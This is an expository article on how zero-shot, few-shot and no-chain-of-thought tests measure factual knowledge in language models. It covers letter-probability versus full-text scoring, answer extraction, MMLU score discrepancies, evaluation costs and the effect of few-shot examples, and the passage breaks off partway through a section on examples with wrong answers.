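# Zero-shot, few-shot and no-chain-of-thought tests of factual knowledge in language models

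## What are zero-shot, few-shot and no-chain-of-thought tests of knowledge?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a knowledge test for one is a set of questions with known answers, on subjects such as capital cities, dates, drug treatments and points of law. Developers publish scores on such tests with nearly every new model, and readers tend to treat the scores as a measure of how much the model knows. The scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. In a zero-shot test, the tester shows the model no solved questions first, while in a few-shot test the tester shows it a few. In a no-chain-of-thought test, the model must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning.

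### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So the probability of a whole response $y$, made of $n$ tokens, to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

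Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, describe a test in which the tester wraps a question in an instruction, samples a response from the model, and extracts the answer. They call a response that contains only the answer a direct answer, and one in which the model writes other tokens first a chain of thought (CoT). The difference could matter because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that has written out some working predicts its answer from both the question and the working. With a direct answer, the model has to do all of the computation internally before it writes the answer's first token.

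A language model learns facts during training, when developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. A model that reliably continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" has that fact somewhere in its weights. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can supply from its weights, without documents or search. Testers have to switch search off to measure it. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, report near-perfect results on their fact questions for models with tools, while the best model they ran without tools got 55.3% right.

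Models also differ in how they respond to a question. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a bare question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to do what a prompt asks. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family released in all three versions: Base, Instruct (which replies without a thinking trace) and Think (which writes the trace first). Other developers combine the last two in a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a Non-think mode and two thinking modes, so the tester selects the mode.

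### The choices a tester makes

A tester has three things to decide, and each is independent of the others.

One difference between these tests is the number of solved examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has none, only the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt starts with a small number of examples, and "5-shot" means there are five. The examples don't change the model's weights.

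Tests also differ in whether the model may write text before its answer, as it may in a chain-of-thought (CoT) setting. In a no-CoT setting, the tester makes the model answer immediately, either by instructing it to in the prompt or by turning thinking off.

The last is whether the model sees answer options. In a free-response question, it sees none and answers in its own words. With letter-only output, it sees options and answers with just one option letter, without CoT.

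For concreteness, here is the same easy question in four settings. A zero-shot, letter-only prompt:

```
The following is a multiple choice question about geography.
Reply with one letter and nothing else.

What is the capital of Australia?
(A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth
Answer:
```

A 5-shot, letter-only prompt:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about geography.

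What is the longest river in South America?
(A) Orinoco (B) Paraná (C) Amazon (D) Magdalena
Answer: C

Which African country has the most people?
(A) Egypt (B) Ethiopia (C) South Africa (D) Nigeria
Answer: D

On which continent is the Gobi Desert?
(A) Asia (B) Africa (C) Europe (D) South America
Answer: A

Which ocean lies between Africa and Australia?
(A) Atlantic (B) Indian (C) Arctic (D) Pacific
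Answer: B

What is the highest mountain in Japan?
(A) Mount Aso (B) Mount Kita (C) Mount Fuji (D) Mount Tate
Answer: C

What is the capital of Australia?
(A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth
Answer:
```

A zero-shot CoT prompt:

```
What is the capital of Australia?
(A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth

Think step by step. Then finish with "The answer is" and one letter.
```

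And a zero-shot free-response prompt:

```
What is the capital of Australia?
Reply with the name of the city only.
```

The correct continuation of the first two prompts is B. After the third, a model might write that Sydney is the largest city but that the parliament sits in Canberra, and then give the letter. The fourth prompt has no list of options, so a model can't guess by picking one.

Researchers do use the other combinations. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models answered free-response fact questions with and without the cue "think step-by-step" in the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 25-shot scores on free-response questions. A table in *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, has separate rows for MMLU (a multiple-choice test, described below), "MMLU (5-shot)" and "MMLU (cloze)". A cloze version usually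 scores the wording of each option instead of its letter. One base model in the table gets 52.5, 54.8 and 42.7 on the three rows with the same weights.

### Where the settings came from

Machine-learning researchers used the terms zero-shot and few-shot learning well before 2020, but their current use for prompts dates from that year, when OpenAI described GPT-3. Until then, language models were usually adapted to a task by fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of labelled examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the model's weights unchanged and put the task into the prompt. They called a test few-shot when the prompt held as many demonstrations as would fit (typically 10 to 100, compared with the five that later became usual), one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held only an instruction in plain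 language. They warned that zero-shot could be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form of answer the tester wants without seeing an example. They took no position on whether a model learns anything new from the demonstrations or only recognises a kind of task it has seen in training.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on "closed-book" question answering, where the model has to answer from its weights. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset with no example questions and answers in the prompt (zero-shot), and 71.2% with examples (few-shot).

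The convention of five examples and a single-letter answer comes from MMLU, a test that appeared a few months later. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They wanted to measure what models had learned in pretraining, the initial training on bulk text, so they tested GPT-3 only in zero-shot and few-shot settings. MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and they set aside five questions per subject as fixed demonstrations. The 5-shot prompt above uses their opening line, with geography as the subject, and their closing "Answer:". After "Answer:", they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable as its answer, so the model never had to write anything. GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Guessing gives 25%, and the team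 estimated expert performance at about 90%.

Fixed demonstrations made it easy for other people to run the same test, which is probably a large part of why the format has lasted. *DeepSeek-V4* still lists 5-shot MMLU scores for its base models, the highest of which is 90.1%. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 5-shot results for a very small base model on a re-checked version of MMLU. The format suits base models because they continue text, and a series of solved questions gives them an obvious pattern to follow.

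Chain-of-thought prompting was introduced in 2022. A later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits Jason Wei and colleagues with few-shot prompts whose examples include the intermediate steps, and Kojima and colleagues with discovering that "Let's think step by step" can draw out reasoning without examples. After that, readers could no longer tell from "5-shot" alone what a model had been allowed to do. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 5-shot scores using examples that each ended in a bare letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, also reported 5-shot scores, but their examples included worked reasoning and their models wrote reasoning too. "Zero-shot" is ambiguous in the same way. Sprague and colleagues used zero-shot prompts to tell the model either to think step by step or to "immediately generate the answer".

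### The tests that recur

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because the best models all scored 86–87% on MMLU, which they describe as mostly knowledge-driven. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, most with ten options instead of four. The team removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than half of eight small models answered correctly, and added harder problems, many from university-level science.

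GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access got 34% right after spending more than half an hour on each question, and experts in the field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The best models now have little room to improve on GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro. In the May 2026 results table of *OpenCompass* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 91.5% on GPQA Diamond and 89.3% on MMLU-Pro.

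SimpleQA is the free-response test of the group. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA Verified is the 1,000-question subset that Haas and colleagues made by removing near-duplicates and bad answer keys. (The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.)

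### Recall and reasoning

People often use the no-CoT settings to measure recall without reasoning. Recall here means producing a stored fact in response to a question. Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps, by combining facts or by applying a rule to a case, whether or not the model writes the steps down.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of GPT-3 knowing a rule but not applying it. The model could complete the list of the order of operations in arithmetic (parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on), but it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

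A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two phrased in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. In each case, more than half of the model's gradable attempts must be correct. A model might name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig, yet fail to name the band that played its first gig there. So a wrong answer can mean that the model hasn't stored the fact or that the question didn't elicit it.

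The line between recall and reasoning is clear at the extremes. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite an MMLU question on what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which somebody who has never met the term cannot work out from the question. They define reasoning more strictly than we did above, as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. They argue that a network that answers in a single pass can run through a fixed sequence of steps but cannot do this kind of open-ended search. If they are right, a no-CoT test rules out long searches but still allows latent reasoning, where the model combines two or three facts internally without writing them out.

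The disagreement matters in practice for medical vignettes, which are short case histories that end in a question. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes one of these as reasoning-heavy. A mechanic repairing a tractor becomes short of breath, sweats and wheezes, and his pupils have shrunk. The question is which treatment is best. A student could work out the answer in steps: the signs fit an overactive parasympathetic nervous system, farm pesticides can cause that, and atropine counters it. But a student who has drilled exam questions may recognize the whole pattern and go straight from "small pupils, wheezing, farm" to "atropine". The paper's knowledge-heavy examples include a shorter vignette about a four-year-old boy with Klippel-Feil syndrome and a raised shoulder blade, where the question is which movement he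 will have trouble with.

Their attempt to sort such questions shows how unclear the boundary is. They took 100 questions from an existing dataset, half labelled "reasoning" and half "knowledge", and asked a medical expert to relabel them. The expert matched the existing labels on 79%, where random guessing would match 50%. A model that used only the number of words in each question reached 72%, so the labels may partly reflect length. Their main classifier, trained on other questions from the same dataset, labelled 32.8% of the questions in 11 biomedical tests as reasoning. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) classifies whole test sets instead, and counts the medical part of MMLU as recall, although MMLU's medicine questions include patient vignettes.

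Better labels on the questions would not settle all of this disagreement, because whether a question calls for recall or reasoning depends on what was in each model's training data. In an example from Nwadike and colleagues, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand can treat the next one as a familiar pattern.

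## How is a one-letter answer scored, and what does it save?

To score a one-letter answer, the tester has to choose a rule for turning the model's token probabilities into A, B, C or D, then compare that letter with the answer key. Three rules are common, and the same model can get the same question right under one and wrong under another. The rules also differ a lot in how much computation they need, which is probably the main reason letter-only tests are so widespread.

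### Three scoring rules

For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and counted the most probable of A, B, C and D after "Answer:" as the model's answer. This rule ignores all other tokens, so a model can get the point even if it would have generated something else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote". The model still gets the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

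Another rule compares the probabilities of the options' full text. Usually the prompt contains the question but no options. The tester appends each option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. This is the cloze format from the previous section. It is biased against long options, because log-probabilities are negative and every extra token lowers the sum. Testers usually correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, as in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, or by the number of characters.

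Length isn't the only thing that can make an option improbable. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, give the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub" whatever the question. For tests with many such options they compare the probability of an option $a$ after the question $q$ with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", and use the logarithm of the ratio:

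$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

The remaining rule is to let the model write and then extract a letter from the text. In the simplest version, the model writes one token, which has to be the right letter. When the model writes more, the tester needs either a search pattern (such as "Answer:" followed by a letter) or a second model that reads the response and reports which option the first model chose. This rule suits chain-of-thought answers because the letter comes only after the reasoning.

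In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a tester asks what causes the phases of the Moon, and the correct option is C.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full text | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Clouds | 0.02 | −3.9 | 1 | −3.9 |
| (B) The Earth's shadow | 0.21 | −6.0 | 4 | −1.5 |
| (C) The changing angle between the Sun, Earth and Moon | 0.16 | −9.0 | 10 | −0.9 |
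| (D) Tides | 0.01 | −4.6 | 1 | −4.6 |

Comparing the letters gives B. Comparing the full texts without any correction gives A, because a single word with a probability of 2% scores far higher than a ten-token phrase with a probability of about 0.01%. Dividing by the number of tokens gives C.

The probabilities of the four letters add up to only 0.40. Suppose that most of the rest is on the word "The", because the model tends to answer in sentences. If the model is limited to one token, it writes "The" and gets no point. If it can continue, it might write, "The Earth's shadow (B) causes eclipses, so it isn't that. The phases come from the changing angle, which is C." A human reader would record C. A pattern that takes the first letter in brackets would record B, and a pattern that matches "Answer:" would find nothing, which testers usually count as a wrong answer.

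### Three MMLU scores for one model

The best-known case of this happening in practice dates from 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a public ranking of open models, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The company's staff traced the discrepancy to the software. They then ran the same models through three programs: the original MMLU code, which compares the letters; Stanford's HELM, which has the model generate a letter; and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which showed the options but then compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. Some of the scores, in per cent:

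| Model | Letters compared (original code) | Letter generated (HELM) | Whole answers compared (Harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B loses 15 points when the program scores whole answers instead of letters, and falls behind Falcon 40B. The two weakest models in the table improve, from close to the guessing rate of 25% to clearly above it. They seem to have had some of the knowledge but not the skill of choosing the right letter.

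The three programs differed slightly in prompt wording as well as in scoring (one of them put "Choices:" before the options, for example). I doubt the wording explains much of the gap, because the original code and HELM also used different wording, yet their scores were within 2.5 points of each other on every model. These two letter-based programs probably agreed so closely because all the prompts included five solved examples, after which a capable model will nearly always write a letter.

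The Harness's maintainers soon changed their program to match the original code, but confusion over MMLU scores continued. A year later, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still reporting scores from non-standard prompts, so it ran the models with one simple prompt format and published every prompt and prediction.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

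One-letter answers are easier to score for base models given five examples than for instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models often open with a phrase like "Sure", in which case the letter probabilities at the first token may have little to do with the answer that follows. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind MMLU-Pro) measured how often this happens. They gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions with no examples and an instruction to "only give a single letter". They recorded the most probable letter at the first token, let the model write its response, and used a trained classifier to identify the answer it contained.

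For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the first-token answer differed from the written answer on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by the first token and 41.0% by the written answer. The mismatch was 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B, whose two accuracies were within half a point of each other. The small Llama model also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but the first-token rule still assigned each one a letter, so the score included answers that no user would have received.

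The models tested in *My Answer is C* are now old, and the trend with size suggests that the problem is smaller in models that follow instructions well. Still, the first-token rule gave lower accuracy than the written answers for all six models. A 2024 follow-up, *Look at the Text*, found that written answers were also more stable when the researchers perturbed the prompts. Only one of the models it tested, a Mistral, was equally stable under both rules, and it was also the only one whose first token matched its written answer.

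### Extracting a letter from text

Scoring written answers can also be unreliable. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scoring with human readers in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, using several kinds of prompt. Four people then read 1,000 responses and noted which option, if any, each response gave as its answer. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the human readers, measured with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance (100 is perfect). xFinder is a model that other researchers had trained to extract answers, and the table uses its 8-billion-parameter version.

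| Method | Free format | Step by step | Fixed answer format | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Humans with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the extraction methods do well when the prompt fixes the answer format and worse when the model writes freely, which can distort comparisons between prompts. With search patterns, the eight models averaged 57.7% under the fixed format and 57.6% when told to reason step by step, so reasoning appeared not to help. With xFinder, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%. The search patterns obscured this improvement because they found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step responses, compared with 0.6% of the fixed-format ones.

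xFinder makes different mistakes. In one response, a model correctly reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked such responses as having no valid answer, while xFinder tended to pick an option. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses of this kind, and xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. One could defend it here, since a teacher marking an exam would probably just take the final letter. It is harder to defend what happened when they gave the extractors deliberately ambiguous responses that chose no option. A smaller version of xFinder still named an option for up to 96.9% of them. The larger version did so less often, but on two of the tests the options it named were correct up to 89.9% of the time, so it seems to have been answering the questions itself. A tester who relies on such an extractor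 may be adding the extractor's knowledge to the model's score.

### Scoring each option separately

Comparing full texts avoids the need for a letter, but if the model can't see the other options, it lacks information it needs for some questions. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) studied this problem on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part. One example is "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", with "puppy" as an option. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse, so knowing a puppy's mass isn't enough. Borchmann used GPT-4o to classify the questions and estimated that 31% of ARC Challenge and 21% of ARC Easy are "hardly answerable in separation".

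When Borchmann put all the options in the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64% to 93% on ARC Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, another science test. Some of the increase may not come from questions like the puppy one, since seeing the options can help a model in other ways.

Borchmann also inferred that several developers had switched formats without mentioning it, by running their models both ways and checking which result matched the published score. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 35.5 points. In Borchmann's own runs, the gain was 6.8 points with separate scoring (57.4% to 64.2%) and 11.7 points with the options shown (79.6% to 91.3%). On either measure, most of the published improvement came from the change of format.

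Some evidence also suggests that separate scoring is a poor guide to which individual questions a model can answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared it with the same model's free-response answers to hard mathematics problems and found agreement of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mathematics is an unfavourable case because the model normally needs to write out its working, which separate scoring doesn't allow. I don't expect agreement to be this low for simple facts.

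### The OLMES standard

Scoring each option's full text separately is still useful for models that haven't yet learned to answer with a letter. Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training. Early on, its MMLU score was at chance when it had to choose a letter, but already above chance when they compared the full texts. After about 400 billion tokens, the model learned the letter format, and from then on the letter score was higher and more informative. For a strong model, full-text scoring can greatly understate what it knows. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC Challenge with letters and 69.0% with full texts, so its error rate was nearly five times as high with full texts.

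OLMES is a proposed common standard for ten multiple-choice tests. It fixes the wording of the prompt, five hand-picked examples per test, and the length correction for each test. It also fixes details such as the space before each answer label. Many models have different tokens for "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space, so adding the space makes the label in the list and the letter in the answer the same token. Each model takes each test in both formats, and the better score counts.

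Taking the better score is a sensible way to handle models of very different strength, but it makes their scores harder to compare. In the published results, Llama 2 7B gets 54.2% on ARC Challenge and Llama 2 13B gets 67.3%. The first is a full-text score and the second a letter score, so some of the 13-point difference may reflect the larger model having learned the format rather than knowing more science.

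### What a single token saves

The case for letter-only tests rests mostly on cost. MMLU's test set contains 14,042 of its 15,908 questions. With one output token per answer, a full run produces 14,042 tokens. If the model writes 300 tokens per answer, it produces

$$14{,}042 \times 300 = 4{,}212{,}600$$

or about 4.2 million. The difference in time can be even more noticeable than the difference in price, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its output one token after another.

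The bill doesn't shrink by a factor of 300, though, because the tester also pays for the prompt. Suppose that a question with its options takes 100 tokens, that each solved example takes another 100, and that an output token costs four times as much as an input token. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Measured in input tokens, the cost per question is then:

| Setting | Input | Output | Cost per question |
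|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, letter-only | 100 | 1 | 104 |
| 5-shot, letter-only | 600 | 1 | 604 |
| 5-shot, letter-only, examples cached | 100 new, 500 cached | 1 | 154 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 100 | 300 | 1,300 |

Without examples, CoT costs 12.5 times as much as the letter-only setting, but with five examples it costs only about twice as much. Over all of MMLU, the examples add about 7 million input tokens. Caching removes most of this cost because the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the tester sends it again. The table uses the ratio in AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* price list, where a cached token costs a tenth of a new one. Caching suits MMLU well because all questions in a subject use the same five examples.

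The cost of the prompt can limit how much a shorter answer saves. In an older experiment, *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, Renze and Guven (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reason step by step but "be concise", and gave them a short example. Responses became 48.7% shorter on average, but the total cost fell by only 22.67%. With GPT-4, 1,000 questions had cost \$16.37 for input and \$10.53 for output, so halving the output would have cut the bill by only about a fifth. The rest of the saving came from the shorter example. Accuracy barely changed overall, although GPT-3.5 did markedly worse on mathematics.

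### Checkpoints and sweeps

None of these sums is large by a developer's standards for a single test of a finished model, but they add up during training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, and test them to check that training is going well. They also run sweeps, in which they train many small models with different data or settings and keep the choices that score best.

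Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, measured the time saved by scoring answer options instead of generating answers. They turned tests that normally require generated answers into multiple-choice tests by adding wrong options, and scored each option by its full text with a length correction. On one graphics card, generating answers to TriviaQA's questions took an average of 30.5 minutes per checkpoint, while scoring the options took 2.3 minutes. For 100 checkpoints, that is about 51 hours versus 4. The saving was largest for code, where generation took nearly two hours and scoring took less than one minute. Averaged over the tests and both of their quicker formats, evaluation was more than 35 times faster.

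The fast multiple-choice score is useful only if it moves with the slower generated score. On TriviaQA it did, with an average correlation of 0.87 across each model's checkpoints. Hangya and colleagues also tried a measure that takes even less compute, the log-probability of the correct answer without any wrong options. Its average correlation with the generated score on TriviaQA was −0.58, so it tended to get worse as the model got better. They can't explain this, but it's a good reason to keep the wrong options. They also recommend running the generated version occasionally. A simple linear model predicted the current checkpoint's generated score to within about 5 points on average on each test, using its multiple-choice score and both scores from three earlier checkpoints.

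Most checkpoints are also base models, which may not follow instructions about answer format. Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters still gives an answer to every question, and there is no need to extract a letter from generated text.

### More questions for the same money

Cheap answers can also buy precision. If a model would answer a fraction $p$ of all questions of some kind correctly, and the tester draws $n$ of them at random, the standard error of the score is

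$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Say that $p$ is 0.7 and that the budget pays for 1,000 CoT answers. Then the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. At the prices assumed above, the same budget pays for 12,500 zero-shot letter-only answers, and the standard error falls to 0.4 points. Now take two models that are really 2 points apart. If each takes its own random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points with 1,000 questions and 0.6 points with 12,500. The gap would be lost in the noise in the first case and fairly clear in the second. (Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the error further, since they tend to find the same questions hard.)

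I think this argument is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a tester can ask more questions only if the benchmark has them. GPQA Diamond has 198, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points at the same accuracy. Asking each question many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the error from having so few questions.

The other is that the formula covers only the error from sampling questions. Gu and colleagues use just 1,000 questions from most of the larger tests in OLMES, reasoning that differences in prompt format and similar choices would generally outweigh the gain from using more. The 2023 MMLU scores support this. LLaMA 65B's score changed by 15 points when the scoring program changed, almost 40 times the sampling error of a full MMLU run. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under one scoring rule, but it doesn't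 reduce the differences between rules.

### Measured costs of written reasoning

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, measured how much longer models take when they reason in writing. It timed eight models on GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to "answer directly without any explanation or thinking", and another told it to think step by step. For the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer, or 5 to 15 extra seconds. For the three reasoning models, they took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 extra seconds, and average accuracy changed by about 3% in either direction.

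The percentages for the reasoning models are smaller partly because these models reason before answering anyway, so the "direct" requests were already slow. When the Wharton team gave no instruction about format, many models wrote out some reasoning by default, so a tester who wants quick, direct answers has to ask for them. The team asked whether CoT is worth the extra time, which is a concern for people who use these models. Someone who wants to measure knowledge may be willing to wait 15 seconds if the answer is more informative.

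The savings come mainly from forbidding the reasoning, so showing the options has little cost advantage once models are allowed to reason. Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, with and without the options, and didn't limit the length of the responses. Every model wrote more when it could see the options. The models typically solved the problem first and then looked for their result in the list, and if it wasn't there, they tried again or went through the options individually. Without the options, they stopped at their first result. A second model then had to compare each free response with the correct answer, but this added little to the cost. The free-response test was cheaper overall than the multiple-choice test with Llama 4 Scout as the grader, and cost about the same with the larger DeepSeek-V3.

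### What current models allow

All of this assumes that the tester can see the probabilities or switch the reasoning off. Testers can usually do both with a model whose weights are public, because they can run it on their own machines. Access has narrowed for commercial models that people reach through an API (a connection to the developer's servers). *MORABLES* (2025), a test built on fables, could still use OpenAI's GPT-4o for letter comparison, because the API gave the log-probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens and the option labels were consistently among them. For the later GPT-5 series, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". EvoLink, a company that resells access to AI models, lists log-probabilities among the features removed for GPT-6 Astra.

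Testers can turn reasoning off in some models but not others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model's lowest reasoning setting is "low". OpenAI gives the same minimum for GPT-6.1 Sol, but says the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra also accepts "none". A tester can still ask Astra or Sol for a single letter, but no setting guarantees that the model hasn't reasoned first, and every reasoning token reduces the savings.

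This makes it hard to compare open and closed models fairly. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used length-corrected log-probabilities for the open models and generated text for the closed ones, because the closed models' probabilities weren't available. Any gap between the two groups could come partly from the scoring rule. Borchmann's advice would help. If the tester shows every model all the options and asks for a letter, the letters read from probabilities and from text are at least answers to the same prompt.

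## What do the examples in a few-shot prompt add?

The 5-shot geography prompt in the first section asks for the capital of Australia after five solved questions about rivers, mountains and other topics. None of the five mentions the capital, but they show that the subject is geography, the options are labelled A to D, and the answer should be a single letter. The example answers are C, D, A, B and C, so a model that tends to repeat letters it has just seen will lean towards C, which is Melbourne.

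An example could also supply the fact being tested, but this is rare on a test like MMLU. Each subject has five fixed examples for nearly 250 test questions on average, and a solved question about one fact seldom helps answer a question about another. An example is more likely to contain the right answer when the questions share a small pool of answers. If every question asks where somebody was born, "Sweden" will sometimes be the answer to both an example and the test question.

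### GPT-3 with and without examples

The largest GPT-3 was a base model, and its scores show how much examples can matter for such models. Brown and colleagues ran the first three tests in this table, and Hendrycks and colleagues ran MMLU with no examples and with five. All figures are percentages.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
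| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 37.7 | – | 43.9 |

GPT-3's weights, and so its stored facts, were the same in every column. Yet from zero-shot to few-shot, its score doubled on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and nearly tripled on WebQuestions, another free-response test. With the zero-shot prompt, the model missed at least half of the questions on these two tests that it could answer with a better prompt.

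The examples raised scores on TriviaQA much less than on the other two datasets. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), researchers suspect that the questions in those two datasets were unlike GPT-3's training data. If so, the examples may have helped by showing the model an unfamiliar style of question and answer.

The form of an answer matters on these tests because the scoring software checks whether it matches a reference answer. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, tended to add extra information even with examples in the prompt, so the software marked many of its correct answers wrong. One example still raised Gopher's score on Natural Questions from 10.1% to 20.1%.

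Examples barely helped the smallest model in the same family, which went from 0.0% to 0.1%. The smaller versions of GPT-3 also stayed near chance on MMLU with or without examples. One would expect this if examples help a model use facts it has already stored, although very small models may also be worse at following examples.

### Examples with wrong answers

Replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones lowers scores only slightly, which suggests that models don't learn how to do the task from the examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models, including GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced each example's answer with one drawn at random from the allowed answers. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 1.7 points on average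 for multiple choice. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they also made every example's answer wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the model kept 97% of the improvement it got from correct examples.

So something other than correct answers was helping. To find out what, Min and colleagues changed the examples in other ways:

- Replacing the example questions with random sentences from elsewhere cost 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. The subject and style of the questions therefore seem to matter.
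- Replacing the answers with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the models predicted answers from questions in the usual way. This happened even in multiple choice, where each question has its own options. Min and colleagues suggest that the options in a dataset have a typical style, such as the names of objects.
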